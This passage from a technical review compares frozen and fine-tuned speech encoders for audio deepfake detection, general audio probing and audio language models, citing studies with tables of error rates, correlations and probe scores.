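E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)]

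The first bracket measures hardness, because it compares detectors that were each trained and tested on the same dataset. The second measures difference, the error added by training on a different dataset from the one tested. For a detector with a wav2vec 2.0 encoder, error rose by 30.3 points from ASVspoof 2019 to In-the-Wild, of which 0.1 was hardness and 30.2 was difference.

Detectors evidently learn cues that work on only one dataset. In ASVspoof 2019, for example, the length of the silence at the start of a recording is almost enough to tell whether it is fake. However, the study's 80/20 split of each dataset may make detection look easier than it is. The training and test parts of In-the-Wild probably share speakers and synthesis programs, so a detector trained there could also use shortcuts.

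A detector's performance on unseen datasets depends heavily on its training data. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on clips in 14 languages collected from seven social media platforms. A detector that combines the XLS-R encoder with AASIST, a widely used detection head, was trained on ASVspoof 2019 and had an EER of 0.15% on that dataset and 49.40% on the social media clips. The same design trained on SpoofCeleb had an EER of 27.65% on the clips and 20.79% on ASVspoof 2019.

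### Frozen rankings on several test sets

In *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) trained heads for 20 frozen encoders on ASVspoof 2019 LA and tested them on eight datasets. XLS-R had the lowest average EER at 17.4%, followed by UniSpeech-SAT at 19.5% and WavLM Large at 20.6%.

How well the encoders' ranking carries over to unseen data depends on the test set. The published scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.73 between the ranking on ASVspoof 2019, the familiar test set, and the ranking on In-the-Wild, so the first was a fair guide to the second. For Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, the correlation with the ASVspoof 2019 ranking is about 0.06. All 20 encoders had EERs between 40% and 57% there, where 50% is chance level, so they had hardly any detection ability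 to rank. The study used one random seed, so small gaps between encoders mean little on any of the sets.

### Two frozen encoders with two heads

In *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection*, Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues (November 2026) paired each of two frozen encoders with each of two heads. The encoders were XEUS (577 million weights, trained on 4,057 languages) and XLSR-53 (315 million weights, trained on 53 languages). The AASIST head uses attention to relate different times and frequencies, while the MHFA head averages the vectors over time with several sets of learned weights. Both heads also received a standard hand-designed description of the sound's spectrum. Each system had fewer than 400,000 trainable weights.

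All the systems trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA without added noise or other augmentation. The test sets were the evaluation part of that dataset, two 2021 sets with telephone transmission (LA) and compressed audio (DF), In-the-Wild, and ASVspoof 5, a large set based on volunteers' audiobook recordings. For comparison, Hurt and colleagues also fine-tuned XLSR-53 with the AASIST head. The table shows EERs in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over three seeds:

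| System | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XEUS frozen, MHFA | 2.12 ± 0.23 | 10.93 ± 1.26 | 7.97 ± 0.58 | 34.04 ± 2.98 | 16.67 ± 0.78 |
| XEUS frozen, AASIST | 2.23 ± 0.43 | 14.61 ± 2.43 | 9.16 ± 2.57 | 36.13 ± 1.95 | 22.97 ± 5.18 |
| XLSR-53 frozen, MHFA | 21.79 ± 16.68 | 35.10 ± 8.26 | 35.01 ± 4.62 | 40.46 ± 7.77 | 39.55 ± 7.97 |
| XLSR-53 frozen, AASIST | 15.08 ± 4.66 | 26.09 ± 0.73 | 29.03 ± 3.02 | 39.10 ± 3.71 | 39.51 ± 4.12 |
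| XLSR-53 fine-tuned, AASIST | 2.54 ± 1.71 | 11.75 ± 0.91 | 6.34 ± 3.62 | 24.37 ± 6.37 | 27.81 ± 2.15 |

Frozen XEUS outperformed frozen XLSR-53 on every test set with both heads. On all five sets, XEUS had a lower mean error with MHFA than with AASIST, and the reverse was true for XLSR-53, although some of these gaps are tiny. The main experiment used the last layer of XEUS but the average of the last four layers of XLSR-53. When Hurt and colleagues reran the MHFA systems with matched layers, XEUS still did better in all ten comparisons.

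Frozen XLSR-53 was very unstable even on familiar data. Its three runs with MHFA differed only in the seed, but had EERs of 10.40%, 14.03% and 40.95% on the 2019 test set. An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Is Broader Better?* (Hurt and O'Donnell, 2026), suggests that much of this instability came from the encoder's large output values. Their typical magnitude was about 770, compared with about 5 for MMS, another multilingual encoder. With the same learning rate, the first trainable layer after XLSR-53 in effect learns about 100 times faster than the one after MMS.

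Rescaling every encoder's vectors to the same size cut the standard deviation of XLSR-53's EER on the 2019 set from 16.68 to 1.63 points and lowered the mean to 3.67%. XLSR-53 also overtook XEUS on ASVspoof 5, with 25.40% against 33.96%. XEUS did far worse there than in the November study, which used a different layer and did not describe this rescaling. A preprocessing step can therefore reverse the ranking of frozen encoders on unfamiliar data, even when the encoders, training set and type of head stay the same.

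Changing the head can also reverse the ranking of two encoders. In the rescaled tests, XLS-R had a lower EER than MMS on the 2021 LA set with MHFA (8.50% against 11.19%) but a higher one with AASIST (11.28% against 9.32%). XLS-R had the lower EER on In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 5 with both heads.

### Frozen against fine-tuned

The cleanest comparison in the November study is between the two XLSR-53 systems with the AASIST head, one with a frozen encoder and one with a fine-tuned encoder. Fine-tuning lowered the mean EER on all five test sets, for example from 39.10% to 24.37% on In-the-Wild, although researchers often fear that it makes detectors worse on unfamiliar recordings. Part of the gain may come from reducing the scaling problem, because fine-tuning can change the size of the encoder's outputs and training only the head cannot.

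Hurt and colleagues put more emphasis on comparing their best frozen system, XEUS with MHFA, with fine-tuned XLSR-53. Frozen XEUS did clearly better on ASVspoof 5 and better by less than a point on the 2021 LA set. Fine-tuned XLSR-53 did better by 1.6 points on the 2021 DF set and by almost 10 on In-the-Wild. This shows that training 0.39 million weights on a good frozen encoder can compete with updating 316 million weights in a weaker one. Because they did not fine-tune XEUS, the comparison does not show whether freezing is better than fine-tuning, or whether the two encoders would keep their order after fine-tuning.

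The fine-tuned system's results varied most across seeds on unfamiliar data. Its EERs ranged from 4.04% to 10.52% on the 2021 DF set and from 18.93% to 31.37% on In-the-Wild. On the 2019 set, the standard deviation was 1.71 points. Frozen XLSR-53's results also varied on unfamiliar data, but they were poor with every seed.

Variation between seeds on unfamiliar data is harder to deal with than the collapsed runs in the Kyoto study, which a developer could spot on validation data. A deepfake detector's validation data usually come from the same source as its training data. Hurt and colleagues tested one fine-tuned run at three points in training and found that its error on the validation data did not track its error on the unfamiliar datasets. A developer would have no obvious way to tell the good seed from the bad one before using the detector.

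Other studies reach different conclusions about whether to freeze the encoder. Viakhirev, Sirota and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable AASIST*, trained AASIST on top of XLS-R with limited data and got an EER of 8.76% with the encoder frozen and 21.67% with it trainable. El Kheir, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Acoustic Grounding for Generalizable LLM-Based Deepfake Voice Detection*, fed the encoder's output to a language model that answered "real" or "fake". Their detectors generalised better with the encoder fine-tuned at a very low learning rate (10⁻⁶) than with it frozen. The two groups used different heads and training settings, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule.

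### When the encoder has already heard the test recordings

An encoder may have been pretrained on recordings from a test set that the head has never seen. *Towards Robust Speech Representation Learning for Thousands of Languages* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the training data of XEUS, which include 25 hours from VCTK and 44,000 hours from Multilingual LibriSpeech (MLS), a collection of audiobooks. VCTK supplied the genuine speech for the 2019 set, the 2021 LA set and much of the 2021 DF set, and MLS supplied it for ASVspoof 5. Chen and colleagues used only the official training part of each collection, but benchmarks that others build from the same collections may still include those recordings.

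Overlap between the pre-training and test data can inflate a score because it probably affects the two classes differently. The encoder was pre-trained to predict hidden stretches of the genuine test recordings, or of others by the same speakers in the same rooms, but not of the fakes. Its vectors for the genuine test recordings may therefore be distinctive in a way that a head can use, and this cue would disappear with genuine recordings from anywhere else. Fine-tuning starts from the same weights, so it does not remove the problem.

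The organisers of the ASVspoof 5 challenge let entrants use pre-trained encoders only if the encoders' training data did not overlap with the evaluation data (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2024). They also removed evaluation speakers who appear in LibriSpeech, because many encoders were trained on LibriSpeech, which comes from the same source as MLS. Researchers who use the dataset outside the challenge don't have to follow the encoder rule.

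Hurt and colleagues tried to limit the concern in two ways. First, they tested a frozen WavLM Large with the MHFA head. WavLM Large has about as many weights as XLSR-53 and was not trained on VCTK, yet it beat XLSR-53 on the 2021 sets, with 22.43% against 35.10% on LA and 9.73% against 35.01% on DF. An encoder can therefore beat XLSR-53 on tests derived from VCTK without having VCTK in its training data. Second, they point out that XLSR-53 was trained on MLS and still did much worse than XEUS on ASVspoof 5, so exposure to MLS cannot by itself explain the ranking.

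These checks are weaker than they look. XLSR-53 is easy to beat if the scale of its vectors made its head train badly, and it outperformed XEUS on ASVspoof 5 once Hurt and O'Donnell corrected the scale. A comparison with WavLM cannot settle the question for ASVspoof 5 either, because Ali and colleagues list WavLM among the encoders whose training data may overlap with that set.

The comparison between XEUS and WavLM is more informative. With the same head, XEUS beat WavLM on the four test sets that share sources with its training data, most clearly on ASVspoof 5 (16.67% against 32.08%). It lost on In-the-Wild (34.04% against 31.83%), the only set with no known overlap. Overlap that inflated XEUS's scores would produce this pattern. But in the rescaled tests XEUS beat WavLM on In-the-Wild by almost 16 points and lost on the 2021 DF set, so the pattern may be due to the setup instead. Hurt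 and colleagues accept that they cannot estimate how much overlap contributed, and they limit their claims to their own training recipe. Measuring its contribution would require pre-training two encoders that differ only in whether their training data includes the test speakers.

### Using a frozen probe to test the benchmark

A frozen encoder can also help check the dataset. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (June 2026), Pagon, Shen and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen encoders for audio, images and video. They argue that if such a simple system scores nearly as well as specialised detectors, the benchmark mostly measures general understanding of speech or images, and a high score is weak evidence that a detector has learned to recognise signs of forgery.

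For audio, they averaged the vectors from each layer of XLS-R over time and trained two kinds of linear classifier on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The best probe, on layer 6, had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.78% on that dataset's test set. The five best single systems they list from the 2019 challenge had EERs from 4.04% to 7.01%. The results for video were similar, with the probe about 1.3 points behind the strongest detector on a scale where 100 is perfect. For images, the probe was 3.3 points behind the strongest detector.

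On the English part of MLAAD, a collection of fakes from many synthesis programs, the best audio probe recognised 88.84% of the fakes on average across 84 programs. Its accuracy was 100% for several programs but 39.2% for DeepGram and 52.0% for Microsoft's VibeVoice.

To explain these differences, Pagon and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of two groups of vectors. For each program g they computed

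Δ(g) = (distance from g to the genuine training speech) − (distance from g to the nearest group of training fakes)

A large Δ means that the program's output resembles the fakes the probe was trained on. Δ had a Spearman correlation of up to 0.78 with the probe's accuracy, so the easily detected programs tended to be those closest to the training fakes. A benchmark can therefore contain many programs but few whose output differs much from the training fakes.

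The audio evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the audit's general argument. The 2019 systems are an old standard for comparison. The XLS-R and AASIST detector that Li and colleagues tested has an EER of 0.15% on the same data, about a thirtieth of the probe's 4.78%. The probe's figure is also slightly optimistic because it is the best test-set result across many layers and two classifiers. The MLAAD result covers only fakes, so a detector that called every recording fake would score 100%.

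A high linear probe score shows only that the encoder's vectors contain a difference between real and fake speech that a classifier trained on labelled fakes can use. That difference could be a genuine trace of synthesis or a shortcut, such as the silence in ASVspoof 2019. The score doesn't distinguish the two, so it doesn't show that the benchmark tests nothing about forgery. The probe could have used the silence, because Pagon and colleagues padded short recordings with zeros before averaging over time.

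They recommend running a linear probe on a frozen encoder while building any new benchmark. If the probe does well, the genuine and fake recordings are easy to separate, and developers can look for the cause before they publish the dataset. A low score is ambiguous, as with any linear probe.

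## Frozen encoders in general audio tests and audio language models

Most critics of frozen tests object that they understate what an encoder can do. Researchers who build encoders for all kinds of sound have instead objected to fine-tuning, because the extra training can hide differences between encoders by improving the weaker ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) support this in *AudioMosaic* by comparing five encoders, including their own.

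All five split a recording's spectrogram into patches, each covering a short stretch of time and a band of frequencies, and process the patches with a 12-layer Transformer of about 90 million weights. They learned from the roughly two million clips in AudioSet, without using the labels. The table shows results on two tasks. The first is to recognise the sounds in AudioSet clips after training on 20,000 labelled ones, scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a system does better at ranking clips that contain a sound above clips that don't. The second uses ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds.

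| Encoder | AudioSet, fine-tuned (mAP) | AudioSet, linear probe (mAP) | ESC-50, fine-tuned | ESC-50, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-MAE | 37.0 | 18.3 | 94.1% | 86.9% |
| BEATs | 38.3 | 8.2 | 95.6% | 72.7% |
| EAT | 40.2 | 12.5 | 95.9% | 83.5% |
| SSLAM | 40.9 | 15.0 | 96.2% | 87.1% |
| AudioMosaic | 42.5 | 29.4 | 97.5% | 93.0% |

After fine-tuning, BEATs, EAT and SSLAM all score higher than Audio-MAE. With a linear probe, all three score lower than Audio-MAE on AudioSet, and only SSLAM scores higher on ESC-50, by 0.2 points. On AudioSet, the five encoders are within 5.5 points of each other after fine-tuning and 21 points apart with the probe. When Huang and colleagues used all two million labelled clips, SSLAM and AudioMosaic tied at 50.2 after fine-tuning but scored 19.5 and 28.7 with the probe.

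Part of the disagreement may come from the training recipes, since the fine-tuned scores for the four older encoders come from their developers' papers, while Huang and colleagues trained all the probes themselves. Whether fine-tuning "hides" anything important also depends on how the encoder will be used. SSLAM and AudioMosaic give the same result when fine-tuned on two million clips, but different results when kept frozen.

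The paper's results on spoken keywords are a poor guide to speech encoders because they mix frozen and fine-tuned scores. The fine-tuned encoders reach up to 99.0%, while the scores for wav2vec 2.0 (96.2%) and HuBERT (96.3%) are frozen results from SUPERB, as the caption notes.

### Layers and attention pooling

The probe in the table averages the vectors of the last layer, which puts some encoders at a disadvantage. When Huang and colleagues probed each layer separately on AudioSet, BEATs, EAT and SSLAM did best at layers 5 to 8 and much worse at the last one. AudioMosaic's score hardly dropped in the final layers. Audio-MAE improved steadily with depth but was the weakest overall, as it is after fine-tuning. Its lead over BEATs, EAT and SSLAM with the last-layer probe therefore comes largely from the choice of layer. A probe that learned how much weight to give each layer did best for every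 encoder, and raised AudioMosaic to 33.5 mAP, 3.3 points above its best single layer.

Averaging over the recording causes a separate problem, because a short event gets lost among the vectors for everything else. Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a learned one. In its simplest form, the probe learns a vector q and computes a weight for each vector h_t:

a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

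The head then receives Σ a_t · h_t. Suppose each vector is a single number and a recording's vectors are 0, 0, 0 and 4, where the 4 marks a keyword. The plain average is 1. With q = 1, the last vector gets a weight of 54.6/57.6, or 0.95, and the result is 3.8. With several such vectors q, the probe can detect several things at once.

Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, compared attention pooling with other ways of summarising a frozen encoder's output. Their basic linear probe used the class token, an extra vector that the encoder produces as its own summary of the recording. The table covers the spoken words of Speech Commands and the same AudioSet task as before:

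| Encoder | Words, class token | Words, attention pooling | Words, fine-tuned | AudioSet, class token | AudioSet, attention pooling | AudioSet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-MAE | 12.4% | 84.9% | 98.3% | 8.4 | 17.1 | 37.1 |
| ASiT | 62.2% | 86.3% | 98.9% | 18.4 | 18.7 | 38.6 |
| BEATs | 87.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 24.7 | 21.9 | 38.9 |
| EAT | 69.1% | 93.2% | 98.3% | 17.3 | 26.1 | 40.2 |
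| SSLAM | 64.8% | 93.8% | 98.1% | 17.0 | 24.4 | 40.9 |

Attention pooling raised Audio-MAE's accuracy on spoken words by 72 points without any change to the encoder. After fine-tuning, the five encoders scored within 0.8 points of each other on this task, too close to rank. On AudioSet, the correlation with the fine-tuned ranking was 0.1 for the class-token ranking and 0.9 for the attention-pooling ranking. With only five encoders, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a frozen test with better pooling can predict the fine-tuned order.

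Encoder rankings also differ between the class token and the plain average. With the class token, the four encoders that both groups tested on AudioSet rank BEATs, EAT, SSLAM, Audio-MAE. Huang and colleagues' probe results, which use the plain average, show the reverse order. The two groups also trained their probes differently, but both called the test a linear probe, so "linear probing" scores from different papers may not be comparable.

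### Frozen encoders that feed a language model

An audio language model answers written questions about a recording. It usually consists of an encoder, a small adapter called a projector, and a language model. The projector merges neighbouring vectors from the encoder and converts them to the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes them like words. If the developers keep the encoder frozen, a frozen test matches real use, because the finished system contains the same encoder that the test measured.

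Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, froze both the encoder and the language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained only the projector. With Whisper large-v2 as the encoder, that meant training 31.2 million weights. Freezing the language model preserves its ability to follow instructions, and a newer language model needs only a new projector. Zhou and colleagues then swapped encoders and kept everything else fixed, apart from how many vectors the projector merged. These are percentages of questions answered correctly, from two benchmarks called MMAU and MMSU:

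| Encoder | Earlier training | Speech, MMAU | Speech, MMSU | Other sounds, MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | Transcription | 60.36 | 50.61 | 75.68 |
| Qwen3-ASR | Transcription | 55.15 | 45.15 | 63.36 |
| AudioSet-Zipformer | Sound labels | 54.05 | 47.00 | 80.78 |
| Qwen3-Omni | With a language model | 54.95 | 45.81 | 67.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | With a language model | 45.65 | 43.31 | 68.77 |

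They conclude that the best encoder on each benchmark is the one whose earlier training stressed the relevant ability. This fits the top encoders but not the rest of the ranking. Qwen3-ASR's encoder also learned from transcription, yet on MMSU it did worse than an encoder trained to label sounds.

These scores also depend on the projector's training. When Zhou and colleagues trained Whisper's projector for another 60,000 steps on questions about speech, its MMAU speech score rose from 60.36 to 65.47 with the same frozen encoder and language model. Its score on other sounds fell by 4.8 points. They tried a second language model with only one encoder, so it is unknown whether the encoders would rank the same with a different language model.

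### From X-ARES to the 2026 encoder challenge

The evaluation framework *X-ARES* (Zhang, Dinkel and colleagues, 2025) has moved from probes towards language models. Its first version scored frozen encoders on 22 tasks, 11 of them on the human voice, using either a trained linear layer or k-nearest neighbours, which needs no training and gives each test recording the most common label among the training recordings with the closest vectors.

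The linear layer and nearest neighbours ranked 13 encoders very differently, with a correlation of 0.28. HuBERT came fourth with a linear layer (average score 0.602 out of 1) and last with nearest neighbours (0.207), while WavLM rose from sixth to joint third. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, because nearest neighbours cannot do speech recognition and covered only some of the others. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that speech encoders do worse with nearest neighbours because their pre-training works on short frames, whereas this method compares whole recordings.

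For speech recognition, X-ARES trains only a small adapter between the encoder and a frozen language model. Whisper's Base encoder had a WER of about 20%. The encoders trained on sound events scored zero, which means a WER of 100% or more.

*The ICME 2025 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge* (Zhang, Dinkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's first challenge, which had one track with trained heads and one without. *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models* (Dinkel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which uses a language model for every task. The organisers froze each submitted encoder, trained a projector and adapted a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, with LoRA. They chose a small model so that the scores would depend mainly on the encoder. The model writes its answer as text, even when the task is to pick a label.

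Track A covered classification and Track B covered transcription and captioning, and the rankings of the 23 listed entries had a correlation of 0.79. The largest jump was by a team that combined Whisper with WavLM Base+ and came 13th in Track A but second in Track B. Results on the speech tasks were uneven:

- On spoken commands, 15 of the 23 entries identified over 98% of the intents, so the task hardly separates good encoders.
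- On counting how many people are talking, nobody got above 55.3%.
- On LibriSpeech transcription, the winner of Track B had a WER of 6.6%. An entry that started from WavLM Base+ alone, with extra training on classification, had 67.2%.

The 6.6% is about what frozen HuBERT Base gets with SUPERB's recurrent head. The top two teams in Track A were 0.4 points apart, and scores could vary by up to 1% between machines, so the order of those two teams means little.

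Two standard speech encoders have surprisingly low keyword accuracy under this protocol. *JASPER* (2026) reports 65% for HuBERT Base and 67% for WavLM Base. HuBERT Base scored 96.30% in SUPERB, but its two scores are not directly comparable because the newer test has 30 words instead of 12 classes and a language model has to produce the answer. Both encoders still reached 99% on spoken commands.

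The top three teams in Track A all used encoders that had already been trained as part of an audio language model, and Dinkel and colleagues conclude that such training is the most effective method. But the entries also differed in many other ways. When Zhou and colleagues swapped encoders in a controlled comparison, the two encoders with this kind of training did worse than Whisper on speech, possibly because the language model in that experiment stayed frozen, while the challenge adapted its language model to each encoder.

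### Do probes, retrieval and question answering agree?

*Unlocking Strong Supervision* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, March 2026) tests the same frozen encoders in three ways, using the protocol from *Revisiting Audio-language Pretraining for Learning General-purpose Audio Representation* (Tseng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The first test is a linear probe on the last layer. The second pairs the encoder with a text model to find the recording that matches a description (retrieval) or to write a description of a recording (captioning). The third connects the encoder to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through a small trained adapter, and the combined model answers questions about recordings.

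The encoders share one design and differ in what they learned to predict. One learned AudioSet's labels. The others learned from 400,000 clips with machine-written captions, by predicting tags extracted from the captions, writing those tags out as text, matching recordings to captions (contrastive training), writing captions, or predicting tags and writing captions together. The table shows results on speech, in percent:

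| Training target | Speakers, mean pooling | Speakers, attention pooling | Emotion, mean pooling | Retrieval by speaking style | Emotion questions, MELD | Emotion questions, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet labels | 18.84 | 58.76 | 67.14 | 49.2 | 47.16 | 25.90 |
| Tags | 37.10 | 52.52 | 66.01 | 49.6 | 39.19 | 48.79 |
| Tags as text | 38.78 | 60.97 | 62.47 | 49.8 | 17.90 | 38.64 |
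| Matching captions | 33.88 | 71.63 | 67.29 | 55.3 | 44.08 | 41.34 |
| Writing captions | 29.87 | 49.94 | 64.74 | 50.2 | 23.47 | 29.90 |
| Tags and captions | 34.62 | 53.40 | 65.31 | 49.0 | 41.70 | 32.86 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that no training method is best for every task. Among the five new encoders, the one trained to match captions did best in retrieval and on all six tasks with attention pooling. The one trained on tags did best at answering questions, and the one trained on both tags and captions did best on two of the three captioning sets. On descriptions of speech, though, the captioning scores of all six encoders were within half a point of each other.

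Changing only the pooling method reordered the encoders on speaker identification, where the rankings with mean and attention pooling had a correlation of 0.14. Tseng and colleagues had reported that attention pooling greatly narrows the lead of encoders trained to match captions over those trained to write them. On speaker identification, however, it widened that lead from 17 points to 26 for the two encoders they had trained on the same 400,000 clips with the original captions.

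But the tests may disagree because they use different datasets, rather than because they are different kinds of test. The emotion probe ranked the six encoders almost as the MELD questions did, with a correlation of 0.89, but its correlation with the IEMOCAP questions was 0.14. The two sets of questions had a correlation of −0.26 with each other. Changing the dataset therefore changed the ranking at least as much as replacing a probe with a language model did.

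Some question-answering scores may also measure little about the encoder. The tag encoder and an older one trained to match captions scored the same on the IEMOCAP questions (48.79%) and on guessing the speaker's age (86.59%). The most likely explanation is that the language model in both systems gave nearly every recording the same answer.

### An audio language model without an encoder

Google's Gemma-4-12B has no separate encoder to freeze. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces, turns each into a vector with a single linear layer, and passes the vectors directly to the language model's 48 layers. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi B. S. and colleagues (2026) froze the whole model and trained linear probes on every layer, using TIMIT, a set of read English sentences in which annotators marked where each speech sound begins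 and ends.

A linear probe that sorts these vectors into 57 speech sounds has about 219,000 weights, so some of its score could come from the probe and the data rather than the model. To check this, Rahul and colleagues trained a second probe for each task and layer on the same vectors, with the same training and test split, but with the labels randomly shuffled. Shuffled labels have no connection to the sound, so the second probe's score reflects only the training procedure and the label frequencies, and only the difference between the two scores is evidence about the vectors.

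| Property and measure | Best layer | Score at best layer | Shuffled labels | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (R²) | 4 | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Voicing, whether the vocal cords vibrate (macro F1) | 7 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Speech sound, 57 classes (macro F1) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Of the other two scores, the one for voicing is higher, but a control probe with shuffled labels already gets 0.50 on it. The vectors therefore raise the score by 0.37 over the control for voicing and by 0.63 for speech sounds.

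This control cannot detect everything a probe might contribute. Rahul and colleagues scored the probes on held-out recordings, where memorising random labels doesn't help, so a probe that had learned to assemble an answer from scattered cues would still pass. A stricter control would give each speech sound an arbitrary but fixed label, which a probe could learn, and compare the probe's score on those labels with its score on the real labels.

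Pitch was easiest to extract from the early layers and speech sounds from the middle ones, as earlier studies had found in speech encoders. The probes also distinguished the starts of words from sound changes inside words, with an F1 of 0.85 at layer 11, compared with 0.48 for shuffled labels. Rahul and colleagues caution that a probe shows only that information is accessible, not that the model uses it when it answers. They tested one model on clean, read speech.

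The results of a frozen test of such a model would depend heavily on the layer. For example, a probe at layer 6 was 99.7% accurate at identifying which of the training speakers was talking. At the last layer, accuracy was 0.4%, about chance, although the speaker's gender was still almost perfectly recoverable.
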